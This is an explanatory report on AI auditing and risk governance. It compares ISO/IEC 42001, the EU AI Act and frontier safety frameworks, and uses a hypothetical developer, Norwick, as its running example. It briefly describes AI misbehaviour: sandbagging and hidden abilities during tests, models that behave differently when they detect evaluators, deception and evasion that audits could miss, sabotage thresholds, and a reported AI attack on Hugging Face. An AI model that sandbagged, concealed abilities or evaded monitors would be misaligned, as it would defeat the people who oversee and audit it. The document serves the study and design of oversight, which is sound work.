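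Another useful check is to compare the number of certificates a certifier issues with the number of auditors it has, much as PIP's auditors could have compared implants with gel. If a certifier has four qualified AI auditors who each spend 150 days a year on audits, it has 600 audit days. If it issued 200 first certificates in a year, the average audit could have taken no more than three days, even if the auditors did no surveillance work. That is less than the shortest base time of 3.5 days, which applies to a client with up to ten people and a single role. An outsider would have to estimate the number of auditors from the certifier's website or its answers to questions. The accreditation body could make the comparison exactly, because it can see the contracts, the calculated audit times and the auditors' calendars.

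## Comparing what counts as risk

Even a strict and competent certifier can only hold Norwick to ISO/IEC 42001, which lets Norwick decide how much risk is too much. The EU AI Act and the safety policies of the largest AI developers set different limits, so a model that satisfies one of them can fail another.

Approaches to risk differ in whose harm counts, who sets the acceptable level of risk, what the assessor examines, and what happens when a risk exceeds that level.

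| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | The organisation, individuals, groups and society | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights a system could affect | Society at large, for catastrophic harm |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The organisation | Lawmakers choose the regulated uses. The provider judges the remaining risk, and authorities can disagree | The developer |
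| What the assessor examines | A management system | An AI system with a particular purpose | A model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around it |
| What follows above that level | The organisation reduces the risk, or its managers accept it | The provider has to fix the system or keep it off the market | Whatever the developer's policy provides, from stronger safeguards to a pause |

### Risk and impact under ISO/IEC 42001

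ISO's management standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, adds "on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. If Norwick plans to release a model in June, a month's delay for extra testing and a model answer that injures a user are both risks in this sense.

Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider how AI risks could affect individuals and society as well as itself. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. In the risk assessment, it identifies what could help or hinder its AI objectives, then estimates the likelihood and consequences of each outcome. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first.

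Risk treatment means choosing what to do about risks. Norwick could drop a risky feature, add a control that makes harm less likely, insure itself against claims, or keep the risk as it is. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The AI system impact assessment, which looks at effects on people, must cover a system's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. The organisation must record the result and consider it in the risk assessment. According to Dhiman, the standard requires an impact assessment where a system could have a high impact on individuals, groups or society. On that reading, whether anyone studies a system's effects closely can depend on the company's first judgement of its potential impact.

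The two assessments can reach different results for the same problem. Suppose Norwick's chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. The risk assessment might rate this as unlikely but expensive, and the risk treatment might be a filter that sends users to a pharmacist. The impact assessment would consider who asks such questions, perhaps parents of small children or people who cannot afford a doctor. If many of them write in Urdu and Norwick has tested the filter only in English, the risk is higher than first estimated.

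ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out and document an impact assessment. Both are guidance, so they bind Norwick only if its own procedures require it to follow them.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so Norwick could decide to tolerate one dangerous answer in every ten thousand medical questions, or one in a million. At a million such questions a month, the first limit would allow a hundred dangerous answers and the second would allow one. An auditor can ask how Norwick chose its limit and whether it considered the people affected, but cannot check the limit against a figure in the standard.

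### Risk under the EU AI Act

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. A late release is not a risk in this sense. Insurance doesn't reduce the risk, because it protects Norwick's finances but leaves the user just as likely to be hurt.

In the EU AI Act, lawmakers classified many uses of AI by risk in advance. Article 5 bans some practices outright. Other uses count as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I) or if the use is on the Annex III list, which includes education, employment and credit scoring. Software that ranks job applicants falls under employment.

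Dhiman summarises the common criticism that this method classifies a system mainly by whether its intended purpose is on the list, with little regard to how likely or severe the harm is in practice. A tool that screens forty applicants a year for a charity is in the same class as one that screens a million. The criticism is fair, but with a fixed list, a provider can't easily move its product into a lower class by adopting more generous criteria.

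The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, and keep technical documentation and logs. The provider must also inform the businesses that use the system, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which it normally carries out itself for recruitment software.

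The provider also has some discretion under the Act, because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. But a public authority can disagree, order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and impose a fine, whereas a certifier can only take away a certificate.

The Act also assigns duties according to the product and each company's role. Norwick sells a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on Norwick's API and sells it to employers, that firm is normally the provider of the high-risk system, while Norwick has separate duties as the provider of the model. If Norwick launched a recruitment product under its own name, it would have both sets of duties. One ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cover all of this work.

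The dates have moved. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, which Dhiman describes as covering AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
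| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

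### The European quality management standard

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then the extended one in August. The first standard they published was EN 18286, which sets requirements for quality management systems at organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, effective 14 October.

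The citation gives the standard its legal force. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
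| Structure | ISO's common template for management systems | Article 17 of the AI Act |
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Not included | Included, because Article 17 requires one |
| Acceptable risk | The organisation's own criteria | The provider's judgement, within the Act's protection of health, safety and rights |
| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, for quality management |

BSI (2026) explained the difference in a webinar shortly before the citation. It described EN 18286 as "regulation-born" and compared the requirements of Article 17 with what existing standards supply. For a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, it put a dash under both ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, indicating that neither supplies one. BSI sells certification and training, so it gains when clients need another standard, but the gap is real. Article 17 also covers reporting serious incidents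 to authorities and monitoring products after sale, which depend on duties in the Act that the writers of an international standard could not anticipate.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while the Act regulates particular systems. The standard also starts from the organisation's objectives and adds effects on people, while the Act starts from harm to people. A company could address the first difference by running its ISO/IEC 42001 procedures separately for every product, but it would still have to replace its own risk limits wherever they allowed more harm than the law does.

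Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, show why examining a particular system matters. They rebuilt software that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive film, and assessed it with a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Their initial data had too little information on people's age and race to test the software for fairness. After they replaced the data and retested the model, they found further problems in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the results. A management system auditor might have judged the testing procedure sensible and missed all of these problems.

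The improved software met the criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. Because the researchers were assessing their own system, the case shows that technical tests can find problems that documents don't reveal, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers also concluded that neither the catalogue nor ISO/IEC 42001 certification was enough to establish compliance with the Act.

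EN 18286 has a similar limit, because its presumption of conformity covers only the quality management system. The requirements for data, human oversight and accuracy are separate, and the standards for them were still in development in October 2026. The software firm with the recruitment tool could fully comply with EN 18286 and still sell a tool that discriminates.

CEPA thinks companies that operate internationally will probably adopt both standards, because ISO certification is recognised worldwide and the European standard helps them comply with the law. Small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors twice. A firm that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can at least reuse its internal audits, document control and training records.

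It also matters who writes a standard that has legal effects. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), to their national members for comment in October 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the process is still in dispute. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called in November for more openness about how the standards bodies work. It is less worrying for private committees to help decide what counts as adequate than for a company to decide alone, but outsiders need to see who sat on those committees.

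### Capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

Unlike the high-risk rules, which depend on what a system is for, a frontier safety framework depends on what a model can do. The developer picks a few dangerous capabilities, tests for them, and links each to safeguards. Anthropic introduced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months (Anthropic, 2026).

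Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's plans for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use one | Maintain or improve filters, access controls, security and the search for ways round them |
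| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace a rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them |
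| Automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of AI development, test alignment and publish the findings |

The policy defines a "competitive cost" as one within a factor of five of what the human researchers cost, and a dramatic speed-up as two years' normal progress in one. If normal progress is equivalent to training at nine times the previous scale each year, a dramatic speed-up is equivalent to 81 times (nine times nine) in one year.

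Only catastrophic harm counts towards these thresholds. A model that ranks foreign names lower would not cross any of them, though Anthropic has other policies for less extreme harms. The framework covers some models that the company uses only internally. The Act's rules on selling systems and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a narrow scope can easily leave out such models.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If a major part of their case is that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

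Thresholds work only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic acknowledges that this has been harder than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

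### The European code for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI brings a version of these frameworks under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through the economy or society. Signatories have to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. They write a safety and security framework, define risk tiers mainly by capability, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

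A signatory also has to say who is responsible for managing risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission department for digital policy, describes four functions: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people who perform these functions need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Norwick's head of safety currently supervises the tests and approves releases. Under the code, Norwick would probably have to divide that work, and someone else would have to check it.

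Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are law. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported on the start of enforcement on 2 August. The Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

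The code still largely leaves it to the developer to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The main difference from a purely voluntary framework is that the Commission's AI Office can see and challenge the developer's criteria.

### Norwick's new model

Suppose Norwick finishes a new model and tests it by asking it to shortlist candidates from 1,000 job applications. Half the applications have local names and half have foreign names, but they are otherwise similar. The model shortlists 60% of the applications with local names (300 of 500) and 52% of those with foreign names (260 of 500). A gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such tests. The model still passes, because the 8-point gap is within Norwick's own limit of 10 percentage points.

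In the second test, the model breaks into a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The previous model never succeeded. Norwick's own safety framework requires any model that can do this to have restricted access and stronger protection for its weights, the files that contain the trained model, but those measures are not ready.

| Assessor | Main question | Evidence that would satisfy them | Result |
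|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, auditing against ISO/IEC 42001 | Did Norwick assess the risks and impacts, apply its criteria and obtain the right approvals? | Dated test results, the risk and impact assessments, the treatment plan and signatures | Probably a pass on the bias test. The hacking result depends on whether the safety framework is part of the certified system |
| An authority checking the recruitment tool under the AI Act | Does this tool protect applicants' rights when employers use it as intended? | Results for different groups of realistic applicants, logs, instructions, and a recruiter who can overrule the ranking | Probably a failure, unless the software firm corrects the gap |
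| A reviewer applying Norwick's safety framework | Has the model crossed a threshold, and are the safeguards ready? | Hacking tests by skilled testers, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and a security review | A failure until the safeguards are in place |

The authority is asking about the recruitment tool, so it has little reason to look at hacking. The Act addresses hacking through its rules on systemic risk, which are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company of Norwick's size might stay below that figure. Unless the Commission designated its model as one with systemic risk, those rules would then not apply, even if the model could break into company networks.

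The reviewer would not comment on the 40 applicants who missed the shortlist, because no possible test result would amount to a catastrophe. If Norwick restricted access and secured the weights, the model would pass with its bias unchanged.

A harmless model can also fail Ruth's audit and pass the other two assessments. If an engineer corrected a spelling mistake in the model's standing instructions and released the change without the required signature, nobody would be in danger, but Norwick would have broken its own procedure.

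Good management does not make a prohibited use legal. The Act generally bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, so a company could not legally sell such a product in the EU for that purpose, even with an exemplary impact assessment and every approval in order.

### When the company sets its own limit

Norwick passed the bias test because its limit was 10 points. Suppose the limit had been 5 until the result came in at 8, and the product team then argued that 5 was unrealistic. If management raised the limit and recorded the decision, the model would pass, and Ruth would find no discrepancy when she compared the release with the policy in stage 2.

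Companies sometimes revise their safety policies after falling short of them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. The revised policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The reason is plausible and the delay was trivial, but an audit under the old policy would have found a breach that an audit of the same work under the new policy would not.

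Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its RSP. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

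Version 3.4 keeps part of the commitment. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

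Anthropic gave several reasons. The ambiguous biology tests made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered, and governments had been slow to act on safety. Some of the safeguards it expected to need later might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

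Anthropic had also considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Changing the commitment openly was more honest, and the new version of the policy added regular public risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviews of them. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic followed its policy could have found full compliance whichever option it chose.

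In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the decision as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Critics also asked why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

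Anthropic and its critics are partly arguing about different things. A pause by one company might make the world less safe, and the criticism does not disprove that. But a commitment to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing difficult, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment under those conditions. Even if the change was wise, it gave other companies and governments that had relied on the commitment reason to trust the next one less.

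Anthropic's public statements do not show whether the Responsible Scaling Policy is inside its certified management system, so it is uncertain whether an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have examined any of this. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review has the same weakness as the stage 2 audit because, under the policy, it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

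### How far the standard limits that freedom

The best defence of ISO/IEC 42001 is that other requirements apply when a company changes a limit, and Ruth could use them to question Norwick's new 10-point limit.

She could start with the impact assessment. If Norwick did not consider how a wider gap would affect applicants with foreign names, it has not properly assessed the effects on people. She could also check the AI policy, which has to guide the risk assessment. If management promised equal treatment in that policy, it would need to explain how an 8-point gap is consistent with that promise. The policy must also include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including discrimination law and any promises in customers' contracts.

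Norwick's method also has to produce consistent and comparable results, which is hard to reconcile with moving the limit after seeing the score. Norwick has to follow a plan when it changes the management system, and its internal audits and management reviews should examine whether the system still works. Ruth might find a nonconformity in any of these areas even though the release followed the current rule.

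This defence works well against a careless or secretive change but is weaker against a deliberate one. Norwick could update its impact assessment, state that more qualified applicants would lose out, obtain legal advice, tell its customers and keep the 10-point limit. If the law and Norwick's contracts allowed that, Ruth would struggle to name a requirement it had breached.

The standard therefore constrains a company most where an outside body has already set a limit. Discrimination law covers recruitment, as do the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. Much less law covers how well a model must resist misuse by hackers, or when a developer must stop training. If Norwick signed the EU code, it would have to send changes in its safety framework to the AI Office, and its auditors could treat the code as a commitment it had to meet. Without signing, its managers could relax the hacking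 threshold with a documented reason and an approval.

Publication is another constraint, but ISO/IEC 42001 mostly lacks it. Critics could object to Anthropic's change because the company publishes its policy and a log of revisions. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make its AI policy available to interested parties where appropriate, but not its detailed risk criteria, so Norwick's job applicants would never learn that the limit had been 5 points.

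Ruth can at least look for such changes herself. She could ask for every version of the risk criteria since the last audit and compare their dates with those of the test results, which would take perhaps an hour. If a limit changed a week after a model failed to meet it, she should ask who proposed the change, what evidence they had, and whether anyone had considered fixing the model.

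## Adding checks for developers of advanced models

Ruth can find out from Norwick's records when it changed a risk limit, but not how the new model behaves when somebody tries to misuse it or whether the planned safeguards would work. ISO/IEC 42001 requires Norwick to assess its risks and act on the results, but it does not require an outsider to run the model, attack its filters or try to steal its weights. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers have proposed several ways to add those checks.

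### Pairing the audit with product reviews

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) ran a pilot that reviewed AI products and services alongside an organisation's management system. According to Sartoretto, the product reviews followed the approach of ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard. The SCC wanted to know whether assessors could trace a company's controls to evidence from the product.

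The pilot showed that companies need a full inventory of their AI systems, records of where their data came from, control over models they rent, and a disciplined way to handle changes. An inventory would matter most at Norwick, because nobody can review an unreleased model that is missing from the list.

The SCC recommends testable criteria for higher-risk uses, and these could cover Norwick's hacking tests. An added scheme could require at least 100 hacking attempts with specified tools, and restricted access for any model that succeeds more than five times. Ruth could check whether both rules were followed without deciding how much hacking ability is too much.

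Sartoretto does not give the results of the product reviews, so it is unclear whether they caught problems that the management assessments missed.

### How product certification differs

A product certifier judges one product, process or service against requirements written for that type.

| | Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | How an organisation manages AI | A named product, often in a specified version |
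| Main evidence | Records, interviews and observation | Tests and inspections of the product |
| Who sets the pass mark | Largely the client | The owner of the certification scheme |
| Effect of a new version | Usually none, if staff followed the process | The certifier may have to evaluate the product again |
| Outside testers | The certifier may not outsource the audit | The certifier may use an outside laboratory |
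| Mark on the product | Not allowed | Allowed under the scheme's conditions |

This approach suits the recruitment tool built on Norwick's API. The tool has one purpose, so a scheme could set the maximum gap between shortlisting rates and the number of applications the test must include. Norwick couldn't then raise the limit from 5 points to 10 after seeing the result.

The approach suits Norwick's model less well. Customers use the model for thousands of purposes, and no test covers them all. Norwick also releases a new version every few months and changes its filters between releases, so a certificate for one version could soon describe a product that nobody uses. A scheme might instead test a few properties, such as resistance to requests for help with hacking, and repeat the tests for every major version.

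### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a much fuller plan for auditing developers. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere.

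Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. At Norwick, an auditor could test the public model thoroughly and never hear of a more capable one that only staff use. An engineer could loosen a filter a week after the test. Two components that are safe separately could be dangerous together, for instance if the model gained access to a tool that runs code. And Norwick could defend its API well but not the computers that store the weights.

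The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough estimates, and the last column gives the forecasts made in January.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, well-hidden abilities, undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
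| AAL-2 | Months | Some access to the model's internals, records of training and computing use, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
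| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An assurance level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, auditors could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the companies whose models are closest to the best available.

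At Norwick, an AAL-1 team could repeat the hacking tests with its own tools and more attempts. An AAL-2 team would also rerun some of Norwick's internal tests, confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It would see Norwick's records of its computing use, but would largely have to trust them and could miss a training run that Norwick had not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect major undisclosed runs only at AAL-3 and above.

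### How the proposal compares with ISO/IEC 42006

| Element | "Frontier AI Auditing" | ISO/IEC 42006, with ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole company, including internal use of models | The scope the client proposes, if it includes all significant processes |
| Access | Set by the assurance level; an unjustified refusal counts against the company | The client lists what it cannot show, and the certifier decides whether it can audit without it |
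| Expertise | Deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance across the team | Minimum education, experience and knowledge for auditors, with technical experts to fill gaps |
| Specialist firms | A lead auditor may subcontract to them | The certifier may not outsource the audit |
| Independence | No shares in the developer for lead auditors; waiting periods for people moving in either direction | A ban on consultancy for clients, and a two-year gap after past advice |
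| Payment | Never dependent on the result; from AAL-3, the money must not come from the developer | The client pays |
| Reporting | A public summary of scope, assurance level and conclusions; the full report for the board | A certificate; the report stays confidential unless the client releases it |
| Timing | Periodic reviews, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring | At least one audit each calendar year, with special audits when needed |

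Frontier audits need skills that few organisations have, so Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in one firm for biology and another for security. But a certifier that did this in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would break the outsourcing ban. Norwick would therefore need separate contracts for the two kinds of audit, and someone to compare the findings.

The proposal's treatment of payment goes further than existing rules but is unfinished. Brundage and colleagues say that a flat fee is not enough, because an auditor may soften its findings to win the next contract, and the Gujarat experiment supports them. They urge progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. Financial auditors often see a risk once one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but a specialist in frontier AI has so few possible clients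 that its first contract might exceed either figure.

The proposal would also have auditors set their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. This addresses a weakness that Ruth could only partly correct. Anyone who compared the test plan with the report would see that Norwick had changed the limit.

The largest gap concerns what counts as safe enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier audits lack accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. Until such criteria exist, even an AAL-2 team would have to rely heavily on the developer's own policies, as Ruth does.

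### Who has used it

No developer appears to have publicly adopted the assurance levels by name, though Brundage and colleagues count some earlier model assessments as AAL-1. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes his new institute as a think tank that plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor. Many of his co-authors work at organisations that test models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and could gain work if the idea spread.

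Parts of the plan have had small trials. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried software that lets a tester examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. They used it only on small systems that were not in live use.

Payment is hard to separate from access, as a larger investigation showed in 2026, when METR investigated an OpenAI system's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work used $400,000 of tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model, and that OpenAI paid for them. METR could hardly have studied OpenAI's models without using them, and few non-profit organisations could afford that much. But an investigator whose budget depends on the company it is investigating has a reason to be careful about what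 it writes.

### Adding a diagnosis to each audit finding

The evidence from an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit can also support a more detailed result than pass or fail. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents a method for doing this with AI that controls physical machines, such as vehicles and robots. The method divides clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. Fixed rules first turn the auditor's answers into the usual findings, from conformity to major nonconformity, and no later step changes those findings.

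The method then adds a separate diagnosis to each finding. The diagnosis records which part of the system the evidence concerns, such as sensing, decision-making or human supervision. The auditor scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five aspects, including whether staff carry it out consistently and monitor its results. The rules convert the scores into a maturity level, compare it with the level the risk requires, and recommend an action, such as a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system.

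Suppose Norwick has a sound procedure for testing its models' hacking ability and followed it once. Ruth would record conformity. The added diagnosis might show that nobody checks whether the tests still work as models improve, and include a recommendation for an outside review.

Surve and colleagues tested the method on a fictional operator of self-driving vehicles. In the test, 89.9% of findings were conforming, but only 34.3% of those reached the high-assurance category. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% depending on how the researchers defined the category. The results show that the method can separate adequate practices from strong ones, but they can't be used to estimate how many real companies would fall short, because the researchers invented the data.

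The researchers also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. They used the method to sort the documented failures into perception, decision-making, human oversight and governance. Because they already knew what had gone wrong, the exercise does not show that an auditor would have found the weaknesses beforehand.

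The rules always produce the same result from the same scores, but two auditors might score Norwick differently. Surve and colleagues state that the method does not estimate how easily an attacker could succeed and cannot replace security testing. For Norwick, it would mainly show where such testing should start.

### How independent AI audits have been

The label "AI audit" gives little information about who did the audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and studied the 58 that examined how an AI system's parts work with one another, with users or with other systems.

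| Feature | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Used an internal approach to auditing | Nearly 75% |
| Proposed a method without applying an existing one | 65.5% |
| Did not specify an auditor's role | More than half |
| Covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI | 29.3% |
| Referred to an established standard or certification | Fewer than 5% |

Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where external auditors have defined roles and required training. Companies use internal auditors partly because they can usually see more data and code than outsiders, but internal auditors are judging their own employer.

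The review's figures do not describe certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Its search ended in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, and relied on academic databases that can miss work in industry. The review also left out ISO standards. It is better evidence about the research that new audit methods would draw on, much of which is untested proposals.

The review also found that audits rarely followed a problem from one company to another. Norwick might test its model on complete job applications, while the software firm's tool sends the model only the first page. If applicants with foreign names more often list their qualifications on the second page, the two products together could produce a bias that neither company's tests would reveal.

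### Why testing the model does not settle the matter

A successful hacking attempt proves that a model can hack the target under those conditions, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that could break into a network one time in ten would still fail ten independent attempts in a row 35% of the time. With fifty attempts, the chance of no success would fall below 1%, but more attempts don't help if the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions.

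The model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it suspects this, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers, and a low score may mean only that it hid an ability.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce found a related effect in August. They gave models the same tasks and changed only who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer did, so testers have lost one way of noticing the problem.

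Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are sound, so Norwick needs tests before release to look for dangers that have not yet appeared, and records of real use afterwards to check whether the tests were realistic.

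Even a perfect test would cover only the tested version. Management audits are useful because Ruth can check whether customers received that same version, who changed its filters afterwards, and what Norwick did about complaints.

### A scheme built on ISO/IEC 42001

The Canadian conclusion suggests a special scheme for developers of advanced models. The scheme could require the whole-company scope, minimum tests for dangerous capabilities, and at least one auditor who has trained or evaluated such models. Accreditation bodies already know how to supervise certifiers, and Norwick's customers abroad could recognise the resulting certificates.

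Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a similar joint offering from the American accountants' association AICPA and the AI assurance company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from such rules, but they would also make it harder for developers to present a friendly consultant's assessment as independent.

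A new scheme would probably take a long time to write. The rules for certifiers came out 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, and models can change greatly in that time. Developers could also decline to take part, and any that joined would still choose and pay their own certifiers.

### Licensed private verifiers

Lawmakers in several US states want private organisations to verify developers' safety work under public rules. Advocates call them independent verification organisations. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, three states passed relevant laws in 2026:

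| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have annual independent audits, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
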